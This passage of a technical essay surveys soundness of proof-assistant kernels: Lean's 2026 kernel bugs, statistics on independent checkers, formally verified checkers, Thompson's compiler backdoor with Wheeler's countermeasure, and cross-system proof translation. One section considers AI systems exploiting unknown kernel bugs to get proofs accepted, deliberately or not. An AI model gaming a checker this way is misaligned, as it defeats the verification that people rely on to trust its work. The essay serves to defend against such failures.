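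Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is much more skeptical of independent checking. Lawrence Paulson co-created Isabelle, which does not normally store complete proofs for other programs to check. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car in case yours breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either.

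Paulson published this on 30 July. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the faults from Selsam's search, and at least one of those would have let a false proof past both the official kernel and Comparator. There are now several cases if we count every false proof that the official kernel accepts and an independent checker rejects. But bug hunters wrote these proofs to demonstrate a fault. The release notes and the first postmortem do not mention anyone discovering a bug because two checkers disagreed about a theorem that people believed.

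An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the Collatz bug or the ones Selsam's search found, because the elaborator catches such errors before they reach the kernel. To trigger them, someone has to bypass the elaborator and send a proof directly to the kernel, which mathematicians have little reason to do. A second kernel could therefore check decades of honest proofs without catching anything. An AI system may bypass the elaborator much more often, so a second kernel is more useful for AI-written proofs.

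Some people suggested restricting the programs that can build proofs in Lean so that nobody could bypass the elaborator in this way. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad material wherever it comes from.

### How much belongs in the kernel

Paulson's broader complaint is that the kernels of systems like Lean do too much. Lean's kernel includes the rules for data types. In HOL Light and Isabelle, separate code constructs data types from a few simpler principles, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in that code normally makes the construction fail instead of producing a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel has only a few hundred lines of code, compared with many thousands for Lean's.

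In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) defends the design that HOL Light uses, which doesn't store proofs. Robin Milner developed this design for an early proof assistant called LCF, along with a programming language, ML, that prevents code outside the kernel from forging theorems. Storing proofs takes a lot of memory, and Paulson observes that only the systems that store them seem to need so many rules in the kernel.

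The bugs from the summer of 2026 partly support this complaint. At least two of the seven kernel bugs were in the code for nested data types. False proofs exploited the two August bugs through other built-in rules for data types. If Lean constructed its data types outside the kernel, the Collatz bug would probably have caused, at worst, a failed construction. But the missing check on 22 July and the fault in the module system have no obvious connection to data types. Small kernels also depend on a runtime and often on a library for large numbers. Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

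A large kernel also makes it harder to write an independent second checker, because people are tempted to port the existing code, bugs included, as happened with lean4lean's data types. The Lean FRO's work on simplifying the rules is therefore worthwhile even for people who want to keep stored proofs.

However, the same bugs are also evidence for storing proofs. According to the release notes for 10 August, three of the five soundness bugs did not affect Comparator users. Exporting the proof and replaying it in a separate process was enough to stop those three, even with the same faulty kernel. De Moura calls this separation one of the main advantages of stored proofs. In an LCF-style system, the kernel usually runs in the same process as the code that searches for proofs. This is fine when people trust that code, but it is a weakness when a possibly hostile AI wrote the code. Paulson's argument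 is therefore stronger as a case for a simpler kernel than as a case against stored proofs.

### Coincident failures in the Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on the same invalid proofs. On 28 November 2026, it listed 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Fifteen checkers rejected all 97, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Another 12 accepted none but declined to judge some. The remaining nine accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total.

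| Checker | Programming language | Invalid proofs accepted | Of these, also accepted by another checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | Java | 1 | 0 |
| nanoclo | Rust | 2 | 2 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 2 |
| canonical-min | Lean | 2 | 1 |
| lazylean | C++ | 3 | 2 |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 2 |
| metalean-slow | Lean | 4 | 4 |
| metalean-fast | Lean | 5 | 4 |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 5 |

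Nanoclo accepts two of the 97 invalid proofs, and lazylean accepts three, including both of nanoclo's. If the two checkers failed independently, the expected number of shared errors would be 2 × 3/97, or about 0.06, and the odds against lazylean accepting both of nanoclo's would be about 1,550 to 1. However, anyone who looks through many pairs of checkers will find some striking overlaps.

It is fairer to count all 36 pairs of the nine checkers. If the checkers failed independently, we would expect about 3.7 shared false acceptances, but there are 29. Some of the excess comes from related checkers. Metalean-slow and metalean-fast come from the same version of one project, and nanoclo-fortran seems from its name to be a translation of nanoclo. Without these two pairs, there are 23 shared false acceptances, compared with an expected 3.4. That is nearly seven times the expected number, not far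 from the tenfold excess in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

The false acceptances are concentrated on a few proofs. Of the 97 invalid proofs, 83 are accepted by no checker, seven by one checker each and seven by at least two. One proof is accepted by six checkers, written in five programming languages, while 28 reject it and two decline it. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern. The Arena's tutorial series, which tests one feature of Lean's logic at a time, supplies 47 of the 97 invalid proofs but only one of the 29 false acceptances, by a count of the listed tests.

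A second checker is still worth having. On average, each of the 36 checkers accepts 0.83% of the invalid proofs, while two checkers chosen at random both accept the same invalid proof 0.047% of the time. Adding a second checker therefore reduces false acceptances about 17-fold, compared with about 120-fold if the checkers' errors were independent. The benefit depends heavily on which pair is used, because in 612 of the 630 possible pairs no invalid proof passes both checkers.

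These figures are weak evidence about the wrong proofs that people will meet in practice, because the Arena's tests are not a random sample. Its maintainers ask for invalid proofs that will help people develop new kernels, and they add tests for bugs that have already been found, as they did after the Collatz incident. The suite therefore overrepresents known problems, and some of its tests are variations on a single fault. The two invalid proofs that both nanoclo and lazylean accept have nearly identical names, so they may reflect a single shared mistake.

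The scores also reflect repairs. The official kernel and lean4lean now reject every invalid proof in the Arena's tests, but both had the Collatz bug in July. Anyone can download the Arena's smaller tests, so developers can adjust a checker until it passes them. A perfect score shows that a checker handles the published cases correctly, but two checkers with perfect scores may still share a fault that nobody has tested for.

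Many of the checkers are immature, which probably makes the overlap look worse than it would be between established kernels. Six of the nine that accept invalid proofs could not finish checking Mathlib. Canonical-min declined 59 of the 97 invalid proofs, so its two errors came from only 38 verdicts. An immature checker can also score well. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes a modified copy of nanoda that rejected all 49 invalid proofs then in the suite, but warns that the checker is experimental and "not intended for production use".

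A fairer test would run each new invalid proof on checker versions that predate its publication, so that no developer could have prepared for it. The Arena archives the results of earlier rounds, but its maintainers warn against comparing them directly because the checkers, the tests and Lean change between rounds.

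## Checkers that are themselves proved correct

After the bugs of summer 2026, Lean's developers could either keep adding checkers and hope that their faults differed, or prove that one checker cannot accept a false theorem. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as the main defences against mistakes in a proof assistant. He thinks testing is the weakest of them against soundness bugs, which tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. Breitner calls verified checkers, which have a machine-checked proof of correctness, "the real fix". Lean now ships with two, con-leche and con-ron, and the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on both when they certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

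### What the proof guarantees

According to De Moura, con-leche's theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is all the definitions, axioms and theorems in a Lean project. A model assigns a set to every type and an element of that set to every expression of the type, in a way that respects Lean's rules. For the one-bit cipher, `Bool` becomes a set with two elements, and `enc` becomes a function that takes two of these elements and returns one.

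Propositions are types too, so they also become sets. In the model in Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, a true proposition becomes a set with one element and a false one becomes the empty set. A proof is an element of its proposition's set. A proof of something false would have to be an element of the empty set, so an environment with a model cannot contain such a proof.

This guarantee covers every file anyone could submit, including files from an AI that searches for weak spots. It makes con-leche a good candidate for the possibly perfect checker in Littlewood and Rushby's model. It also requires con-leche to refuse some axioms, because adding an axiom that contradicts the rest of the project leaves the result with no model.

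The theorem does not guarantee that con-leche accepts valid proofs, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy it. In the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche accepts 144 of the 150 valid proofs and none of the 97 invalid ones, though it declines to judge three of those.

### What it takes for granted

Carneiro's model uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory behind its model is consistent, and anyone who trusts Lean already assumes about as much. Lean's type theory was already known to be consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole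 numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated this way, so a valid Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof exists in this set theory too.

Nobody can remove the assumption of consistency altogether, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It states that a consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If somebody proved in Lean, with no assumptions, that a checker for all of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of "false", Lean would have proved its own consistency. This could happen only if Lean were inconsistent, and the proof would then be worthless, because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

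A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. For example, Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, uses a small part of Lean's logic to prove that ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) is consistent, assuming only that every proposition is either true or false. But someone who doubted ZF would hardly be reassured by a proof in a system at least as strong. Using a stronger system to justify Lean would have the same problem.

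The other assumptions are more mundane. Con-leche's correctness proof is a Lean proof that the official kernel checked, so a soundness bug in that kernel could have let a false proof through. The theorem also concerns con-leche's source code, while users run a compiled program. In Lean's logic, a whole number is zero or the successor of another whole number, but the compiled program calculates with a library for large numbers. Carneiro notes that a programmer can even tell the compiler to run entirely different code from what the kernel checks. The August bugs in Lean's runtime and in GMP could therefore have affected a verified kernel too. The operating system and the hardware also have to work correctly.

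### What lean4lean's verification found

Lean4lean closely copies the methods of Lean's official C++ kernel, so it is a weak independent check on that kernel but a useful program to verify. Carneiro found that most of the bugs and oddities he met while formalizing lean4lean were also in the official kernel, so he hopes that proving lean4lean correct will also provide strong evidence that the official kernel is correct.

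He wrote an abstract version of Lean's typing rules, using simpler expressions than the working kernel does, and defined how the two kinds of expression correspond. He then specified what each part of the kernel must achieve. For instance, if the function that compares two expressions reports that they are equal, their equality must be derivable from the typing rules. The function may miss some equalities, since this can only cause false rejections.

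Four central functions call one another recursively, and on some unusual expressions Lean's evaluation never ends. Lean4lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough to check all of Mathlib, and Carneiro's proof works by induction on the number of calls remaining. He has proved that these four functions meet their specifications, but the published proof does not cover data types or the step that adds a new definition or theorem to the environment. Checking a project requires that step. The Collatz bug was in the unverified code for data types. De Moura writes in his first postmortem that trying to finish that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

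The verification uncovered another soundness bug. Lean's expressions can contain variables that get their meaning from a surrounding expression, and each expression stores a number showing how far out its variables reach. Lean kept this number in 20 bits, which can hold values up to about a million. If the number was too large, Lean printed an error and continued with zero, the value for an expression with no such variables. The kernel could then treat an expression that depended on a variable as a constant.

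Carneiro could turn a variant of this bug into a contradiction by nesting a variable under 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) layers. The kernel failed to detect the variable and could be made to treat two different universes as equal. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes such as the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. A tester would be unlikely to try an expression that deep. Carneiro found the bug by working backwards from a routine lemma he could not prove.

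A second kernel might not have caught it, because Lean4lean and the official kernel share the code that defines expressions, including the stored number. Lean now crashes when the number is too large, but Carneiro's verification still relies on an assumption about the number that is false in Lean's logic. A false assumption can in principle prove anything, so people who rely on a verified checker should inspect the axioms behind its correctness proof.

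Working on the proof also led Carneiro to add a check that the official kernel lacked. Both kernels add whole numbers with a built-in shortcut, and lean4lean checks that this shortcut agrees with the file's definition of addition. To exploit the missing check, someone would have to replace part of Lean's core library.

Carneiro also found a mistake in his own thesis. He thought he had proved that an expression has essentially only one type, but one of the lemmas was wrong, and he now lists the result as a conjecture. Lean's consistency does not depend on this result, but the proof that the kernel works correctly needs some version of it. In October 2026, de Moura said he expected the whole verification to be finished within a few months, and by early December Breitner had heard rumours that AI had completed lean4lean's theory.

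### Con-leche and con-ron

Carneiro had been working on lean4lean since at least March 2024, and Breitner did not want to wait for him to finish. On 30 July 2026, Breitner asked Claude for a different kind of checker, one that would justify each step in a simpler logic based on set theory. The checker might have faults, but each proof it accepted would come with its own justification.

Within a few weeks, Breitner's checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. Part of the slowness came from the most basic step in Lean's calculations, which applies a function to an argument by substituting the argument into the function's body. In an ordinary checker, the typing rules already guarantee that the argument has the right type. Breitner's checker had established only that the result belonged to some set, so for every proof it had to confirm separately that the function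 was a function and that the argument was in its domain.

A verified checker avoids this problem because its developers prove once that all its steps are justified. Claude wrote the verified checker con-leche and its correctness proof under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner, and Lean's developers released them by mid-October. When verifying a kernel took years, adding another unproved checker was the only practical way to get more assurance quickly. Now an AI can help produce a verified checker in about the time a person might need to write an unproved one.

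Con-ron addresses the gap between con-leche's source code and the compiled program. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Aeneas translates Rust code into Lean, where people or AI systems can prove theorems about it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes the same approach for cryptographic code used with Ethereum. If Aeneas translated a Rust feature wrongly, the proof would be about a slightly different program from the one people run. For con-ron, this would usually be harmless as long as users also ran con-leche.

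The table lists faults that could still make con-leche accept a false theorem, and whether another checker might reject it.

| Fault | Could con-ron help? | Could nanoda help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's compiler, runtime or number library | Yes, unless the Rust version has a matching fault | Yes, for the same reason |
| A mistake in con-leche's algorithm, hidden by a flawed correctness proof | No, because it follows the same algorithm | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake |
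| Operating system or hardware | Only if it runs on a different system | Only if it runs on a different system |
| Inconsistent set theory | No | No |

The proof covers mistakes in the algorithm, which separately written programs often share, and con-ron covers mistakes in the compiler and runtime. Nanoda is still worth adding because it does not depend on the correctness proof.

### Verified checkers for Rocq and HOL Light

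Rocq's counterpart is MetaRocq, a type checker written and verified in Rocq itself. Carneiro built a complete checker first and left much of the proof for later, while the MetaRocq team has proved more about a checker with fewer features. They have shown that it accepts every correctly typed expression in the part of Rocq it covers and rejects incorrect ones. But according to Carneiro, it cannot yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks some features the library uses.

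MetaRocq also has to assume that evaluation always ends, another assumption that Gödel's theorem makes impossible to prove within Rocq. It also assumes that the guard checker, the part of Rocq that decides whether a recursive definition is acceptable, works properly. This second assumption is a significant gap because the guard checker has caused soundness bugs. Even so, the work on MetaRocq uncovered a bug in Rocq, much as Carneiro's work did in Lean.

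Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues developed Candle, a verified version of the whole HOL Light proof assistant. They built it on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that every theorem the program outputs is valid in higher-order logic. The proof applies to the machine code that the processor runs, so it does not depend on trusting the compiler. Candle uses proof to close the gap that con-ron addresses through diversity. HOL Light's very small kernel made the verification easier. A similar result for Lean would need a verified Lean compiler, and De Moura wants to verify parts of the existing one.

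### Diverse double-compiling

The idea of checking one compiler with another is older than these checkers. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how somebody could hide a malicious change in a compiler. The altered compiler recognizes a certain program, such as the one that checks passwords, and inserts a backdoor. It also recognizes its own source code and inserts both tricks into the new compiler. People can then read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. The same attack could make a proof checker accept any proof with a secret mark.

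David A. Wheeler's method for detecting this, diverse double-compiling, requires the source code of the suspect compiler (A) and a second compiler (T) from a different origin.

1. Compile A's source code with T. The resulting program should behave like A, although its machine code will look different because T produced it.
2. Use that program to compile A's source code again. Since it behaves like A, it should produce the same machine code that A produces from its own source.
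3. Compare the output with the suspect copy of A, byte for byte.

If the files are identical, A matches its source code unless T contains a corresponding trick. If they differ, the cause could still be innocent, such as a date stored in the file. T can be slow and can even have faults, as long as they do not affect this compilation. Wheeler used the method successfully on the GNU C compiler and also used it to detect a maliciously corrupted Lisp compiler from Wolfgang Goerigk's published work.

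Con-leche and con-ron apply the same reasoning to checkers, with two differences. If Wheeler's method produces an identical copy of the compiler, this shows that the compiler is faithful to its source on every input, while con-leche and con-ron have to agree again on each new proof. But Wheeler's method cannot reveal an honest mistake in A's source code, because every correct compilation reproduces it. If such a mistake in Lean's compiler made con-leche accept a false proof, con-ron would probably reject the proof. Thompson's attack is also conceivable in Lean, because much of Lean is written in Lean. Applying Wheeler's method to it would require a second Lean compiler.

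### When AI writes the proofs and the checkers

Xena describes the sceptical view that Lean could have more soundness bugs and that AI systems will exploit whatever gets their work accepted. A sceptic could add that Claude worked on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-leche's correctness proof, so all three might share a blind spot.

Suppose that Claude misunderstands one of Lean's rules, builds the wrong rule into con-leche and also relies on it in a proof about prime numbers. If the wrong rule holds in the set-theoretic model, con-leche will accept some proofs that break Lean's official rules, but it won't accept a proof of something false. If the rule fails in the model, con-leche's correctness theorem will normally be false, and Claude won't be able to prove it unless the official kernel accepts an invalid proof. For the misunderstanding to let a false result through, it therefore has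 to coincide with a soundness bug in the official kernel, which Claude did not write.

Klaus and colleagues go further and conclude that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof. They wrote this in May 2026, before that summer's soundness bugs came to light. An AI might have used a still-unknown soundness bug to prove con-leche correct, deliberately or not. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to, which makes deliberate use unlikely but does not rule it out for later models.

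Con-leche's correctness proof is easier to defend than the stream of new theorems from AI systems, because many kernels can check the same proof and recheck it after each bug fix. The Arena includes a test named "con-leche", which presumably contains this proof along with the program. The Arena's pages *Checker "official"*, *Checker "kiota"* and *Checker "rpylean"*, along with its page for lean4lean, all list the test as accepted. The official kernel, in a version released after the summer's fixes, took 3.6 minutes.

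Kiota's acceptance adds the most evidence because its developer wrote the checker from scratch in Rust and it accepts none of the Arena's invalid proofs. Rpylean, a Python kernel, accepts four of those proofs, so its acceptance is weaker evidence. Acceptance by lean4lean doesn't add much because lean4lean is too similar to the official kernel.

Counting such verdicts will become less informative if AI models write most of the new kernels. In February 2026, in the same online discussion as Rute, Breitner counted five checkers in the Arena, and by December there were 36. Claude Code wrote all of at least one of the newer ones. Its page, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, describes it as sound by construction, but it accepts two invalid proofs, while con-leche, also by Claude, accepts none. Two programs are too few to generalize from, but the difference is a good reason to ask for a machine-checked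 proof of soundness rather than a description.

No kernel can determine whether con-leche's correctness theorem means what people think it does. If Claude had defined "accepts" or "model" in a way that made the theorem trivial, every kernel would still correctly accept the proof. Breitner and other experts therefore have to read those definitions, but not the proof. Con-leche's comparison of a theorem with a challenge file also has to be checked separately, because the correctness theorem is about models and does not cover it. A fault in the comparison could make con-leche approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities also used Comparator to confirm that the theorem matched the challenge file.

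## Moving a proof to a system with a different foundation

Every Lean kernel implements the same logic and receives the same library definitions. If Lean's logic allowed a contradiction, or if Mathlib defined a limit wrongly, running more kernels would not reveal the error. To vary the logic and the library, someone has to move the proof to a proof assistant with a different foundation, such as HOL Light or Isabelle, or at least to one with a related foundation and a separate library, such as Rocq.

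There are three ways to move a proof to another system. A program can translate the expanded proof step by step. A person can prove the theorem again in the other system. Or an AI can rewrite the definitions, statements and proofs for the other system, using the original as a guide. The table shows when each method is likely to expose an error in the original.

| Error in the original | Mechanical translation | New proof by a person | Rewrite by an AI |
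|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid step that a kernel bug let through | Yes | Only if the theorem is false | Only if the theorem is false |
| Contradiction in the logic | Only if the new logic is free of it | Only if the new logic is free of it | Only if the new logic is free of it |
| Wrong definition in the library | Only if someone compares it with the new library's definition | Probably, if the author uses the new library | Only if the AI uses the new library instead of copying the old definition |
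| Formal statement that does not match the informal claim | No | Possibly, if the author starts from the informal claim | Usually not |

A mechanical translation rechecks the original proof, while the other two routes recheck only the theorem. If a Lean proof relies on a soundness bug, the translated proof contains the same invalid step, and the new kernel should reject it. Someone who proves the theorem again may find a valid argument and never learn that the original was faulty. The new proof is good enough for most users, because they care about the theorem. But a failed attempt to reprove it is weak evidence of an error, since the new library may lack a lemma the proof needs.

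In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) describes proving all the theorems of one of his papers in Lean and then again in HOL Light. Formal proofs took him a few weeks per paper, and two of them came to 2,150 and 9,951 lines. Many mathematicians could find time to write a second proof of that size, but nobody could rewrite the 17-million-line Riemann proof by hand. Bernstein also wrote both versions himself, so if he had misunderstood what a theorem should state, he could have made the same mistake twice.

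### Translating HOL Light's libraries into Rocq

*Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (Blanqui and Gontard, 2026) translates more than 20,000 theorems from HOL Light to Rocq. This first requires representing HOL Light's logic in Rocq. HOL Light starts with only two types, one for truth values and one for an unspecified infinite collection of "individuals". The translation turns truth values into Rocq propositions and individuals into natural numbers, though any infinite type would do. Every HOL Light type has at least one element, but a Rocq type can be empty, so the translation represents each HOL Light type as a Rocq type together with one of its elements.

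The translation then needs HOL Light's axioms, which all follow in Rocq from three assumptions: functions that agree on every input are equal, equivalent propositions are equal, and if something with a given property exists, one can pick it. Adding axioms to a different logic is risky because they may contradict it. These three were inconsistent with Rocq's logic before version 8.0, and the wish to use them was one of the main reasons its developers changed it. An earlier version could have accepted the whole translated library even though it could also have accepted a proof of "false".

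The next step is to replay the proofs. A program called Hol2dk records every inference in HOL Light and writes it in Dedukti, a language designed to express many different logics. Another program, Lambdapi, converts the Dedukti files to Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks them. Rocq will normally reject a proof if either program garbles one of its steps. But a program could also garble the statement of a theorem, and Rocq might then accept a proof of a different theorem, so people still have to compare the translated statements with the originals.

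HOL Light spells out even trivial steps, such as renaming a variable, so the translated proofs are enormous. The table gives the figures for the base library and for Multivariate, a large library of analysis and topology.

| Library | Time in HOL Light | Size of the Rocq proofs | Time to check in Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 min 10 s | 1 GB | 10 min |
| Multivariate | 2 h 30 min, including recording | 91 GB | 21 h |

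Rocq therefore takes roughly eight or nine times as long as HOL Light. An earlier version of the tools could not check Multivariate. Blanqui and Gontard made this possible by splitting large proofs into several files, running more checks in parallel and removing unnecessary dependencies.

At this point Rocq has thousands of theorems about a copy of HOL Light's natural numbers, but Rocq users want theorems about Rocq's own. The last step, called alignment, replaces the copy with Rocq's definition. HOL Light defines its natural numbers by two equations that link them to the individuals. To use Rocq's natural numbers instead, Blanqui and Gontard had to write functions that convert between those numbers and the individuals, then prove that the functions satisfy both equations. For addition, they proved that HOL Light's function and Rocq's are equal. Their alignments take about 8,000 lines of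 Rocq, although they automated much of the work. One of their tactics worked on 71 of the 72 recursive functions they tried it on.

Alignment also makes checking slower. Mathcomp is a large mathematical library for Rocq, and each translated file that uses its definitions has to load it, which takes more than seven seconds. This increases the time for the base library from 10 to 50 minutes, and Multivariate now takes several days. The tools can replace a name but not an expression, so they cannot, for example, replace HOL Light's type of complex numbers, which has no name and is written as ℝ².

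The published package contains the definitions and statements but leaves out the proofs because they are too large. People who install it are trusting that somebody else checked the proofs. To cross-check the results, they need to run the script that regenerates the proofs.

Translating from HOL Light to Isabelle is easier because both use higher-order logic. Blanqui and Gontard describe the alignment proofs for that pair as much simpler.

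A common format reduces the number of translators needed. Four proof assistants need 12 direct translators, one for each direction of each pair, but only eight if each system can export to Dedukti and import from it. Vaishnav (2025) makes this argument and also lists cross-checking Lean's libraries as a reason to translate them. The format need not add much bulk. According to *Dedukti* (2023), a 10-megabyte library shared by systems like HOL Light becomes 21.5 megabytes of compressed Dedukti files. However, the alignments cannot be reused in other systems. Blanqui and Gontard proved theirs in Rocq, so anyone who wants the same theorems in Lean would have to prove the alignments again there.

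### Why Lean's proofs are harder to translate

In 2020 Gaëtan Gilbert released a modified version of Rocq, then called Coq, that could read Lean's export files. His post *Alpha Announcement* explains that he had to add a rule to Coq's logic that makes any two proofs of the same equality interchangeable. The modified version still could not check all of Lean's standard library. *Coq as a lean type checker*, a discussion started by Spitters (2020), describes a typical obstacle, the proof that 0 < 2 in an ordered field. The mathematics is trivial, but the checker had to determine whether two expressions compute to the same result. The work this takes can depend heavily on which definitions a checker expands first, and Lean's users write proofs that suit Lean's order. Rocq now lists the import tool as an ordinary plugin for version 9.1.

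Lean's logic is harder to encode in Dedukti than HOL Light's. One obstacle is proof irrelevance, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are identical. Suppose a function takes a list and a proof that it has at least three items, and returns the third. If two people supply different proofs, Lean automatically treats the results as the same. Without the rule, the two results are different expressions, and a translated proof that swaps one for the other will fail. Blanqui and Vaishnav (2026), in *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti*, first run Lean4Less, a tool that inserts an explicit proof of equality wherever Lean relied on the rule.

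Universe levels are another obstacle. A Lean theorem can use variables such as *u* and *v* for the levels of its types, and the checker must recognize that max(*u*, *v*) and max(*v*, *u*) are the same level. Dedukti compares expressions by rewriting them in a fixed direction until nothing more changes, but a rule that swaps *u* and *v* could be applied forever. Blanqui and Vaishnav give every level variable a number, so that Dedukti can sort the variables into a standard order and compare the results.

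An early translator from Rocq to Dedukti avoided this difficulty by merging all the levels into one. The resulting logic had a type of all types, which made it inconsistent. Passing a check in that logic did not show that a theorem was true, even though the check used a different program and a different foundation.

Blanqui and Vaishnav's translator works on test files and small mathematical libraries. It cannot yet handle Lean's built-in arithmetic on large numbers or scale to larger libraries, so the Riemann proof is far beyond what it can translate. Blanqui and Vaishnav have proved that valid Lean proofs stay valid after translation, assuming that every expression has essentially one type, which Carneiro now lists as a conjecture. This mainly guards against false rejections. Ruling out false acceptances requires the converse, that a translated statement is provable in Dedukti only if the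 original is provable in Lean. They expect this to follow from earlier work but have not proved it for the whole translation.

### When the same name means something different

Proof assistants often give a value to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. In both Lean and HOL Light, 1/0 is 0 for real numbers. This makes 1/(1/*x*) = *x* true for every real number, because both sides are 0 when *x* is 0. Rocq's standard library originally left the value of 1/0 unspecified, so the case *x* = 0 was unprovable there. In a library that set 1/0 to 5, the theorem would be false, because 1/(1/0) would be 1/5, not 0.

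Remainders raise the same problem. Bernstein quotes a HOL Light theorem that *m* mod *n* = *m* exactly when *n* = 0 or *m* < *n*. It holds because HOL Light defines *m* mod 0 as *m*. If another library defined *m* mod 0 as 0, the theorem would be false for *m* = 5 and *n* = 0. A translator that only matched names would produce this false statement, but the proof would fail, which would at least alert someone to the mismatch.

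A mismatch between definitions is dangerous when it leaves the theorem provable. Blanqui and Gontard translated the ratio test, which says that a series converges if there is some *c* below 1 such that, from some point on, each term is at most *c* times as long as the previous one. HOL Light uses the Euclidean length of a vector, while Mathcomp's analysis library uses the largest coordinate. If one term is (1, 1) and the next is (1.1, 0), the Euclidean length falls from about 1.41 to 1.1, which satisfies the condition with *c* = 0.8. By Mathcomp's measure the length rises from 1 to 1.1, so the condition fails. The ratio test is true for both measures, so a translator that matched them by name could produce a valid theorem about the wrong kind of length, and no kernel would reject it.

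HOL Light also cannot define a type that depends on a number, such as the vectors with *n* coordinates, so it uses a type with *n* elements to stand for the dimension. If that type is infinite, the dimension counts as 1. The translated ratio test keeps this convention, so for an infinite type it is a theorem about the real line, which a reader could easily miss.

An author may also deliberately extend a function beyond its natural domain. Bernstein wanted to reason about rearrangements of the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, but HOL Light's simplest notation for functions only works on whole types. On the advice of HOL Light's author, he used rearrangements of all the natural numbers that leave every number from *n* upwards in place. A second author might well choose a different representation, and somebody would then have to show that the two theorems mean the same thing.

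### Proving that two definitions agree

The real numbers are the most important case, because HOL Light and Rocq construct them very differently. HOL Light represents a non-negative real number by a function *f* on the natural numbers for which *f*(*n*)/*n* approaches that number as *n* grows. For √2, *f*(*n*) could be *n*√2 rounded down, so that *f*(5) = 7 and *f*(1000) = 1414, which give the approximations 1.4 and 1.414. Different functions can approach the same number, so HOL Light groups those functions together. It then represents every real number, including the negative ones, by pairs of non-negative numbers whose difference is that number.

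Blanqui and Gontard used a classical theorem that there is essentially only one complete ordered field, because comparing these constructions piece by piece would be impractical. "Complete" means that every nonempty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. They proved that the translated HOL Light reals and Rocq's own reals are both complete ordered fields, so the two must have the same structure.

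The match between the two systems' numbers has to preserve arithmetic. A one-to-one correspondence that swapped 2 and 3 would still pair off all the numbers, but it would turn 1 + 1 = 2 into 1 + 1 = 3. Blanqui and Gontard therefore needed a correspondence that preserves addition, multiplication and order before they could align those operations.

For the ratio test, they defined the Euclidean length in Rocq and proved how it relates to Mathcomp's measure of length. For a given dimension, the two differ by at most a fixed factor, so they give the same limits. They also proved that HOL Light's vectors and Mathcomp's are the same type for every positive dimension *n*. All the alignments for this theorem took about 500 lines.

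This kind of proof checks both the original definition and its translation, and it compares definitions written by separate groups of people. Running another kernel on the original library does none of this. If HOL Light's definition of the real numbers had been wrong, or if Hol2dk had mistranslated it, the translated type would probably not have been a complete ordered field and the proof would have failed.

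### Flyspeck

Thomas Hales's Flyspeck project, which completed the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, had to join parts from two proof assistants. Most of the proof is in HOL Light, but one large computation is in Isabelle. It lists all the "tame" graphs, which are the networks that a counterexample could produce. The HOL Light part then rules out each graph on the list.

The team restated the Isabelle proof's conclusion in HOL Light as an assumption instead of translating the proof, so what they proved in HOL Light is that the Kepler conjecture is true if the list is complete and certain inequalities hold. They proved the inequalities in separate HOL Light runs, which took about 5,000 processor-hours.

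Neither kernel could check that the statement in Isabelle and the assumption in HOL Light meant the same thing. A person had to compare them, along with the definitions they use. This is much easier than comparing proofs, because both systems use higher-order logic and the statements concern finite graphs. But if one definition had been missing a condition, the whole proof could have been incomplete even though both halves were valid.

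Mark Adams, who worked on Flyspeck, used it as his main example in arguing that people outside a project should audit such proofs. He proposed moving the HOL Light part into HOL Zero, a small proof assistant he had designed to be especially trustworthy, and having an auditor review the final statement, definitions and axioms there. This would guard against a fault in HOL Light or a misleading display of the theorem, but someone would still have to compare the Isabelle statement by eye. A full translation of the Isabelle proof would have let a machine make that comparison, provided somebody had first aligned the definitions.

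### AI translation between proof assistants

AI models often fail to translate a proof between systems when they have only one attempt. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested five models on translation between Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. The best model produced acceptable versions of 29.1% of the statements and 10.5% of the proofs. It translated 29.7% of the proofs in self-contained files but only 5.2% of those that relied on existing libraries. Translating between two systems with related foundations was hardly any easier. The main obstacle for AI therefore seems to be reliance on existing libraries rather than differences in foundations.

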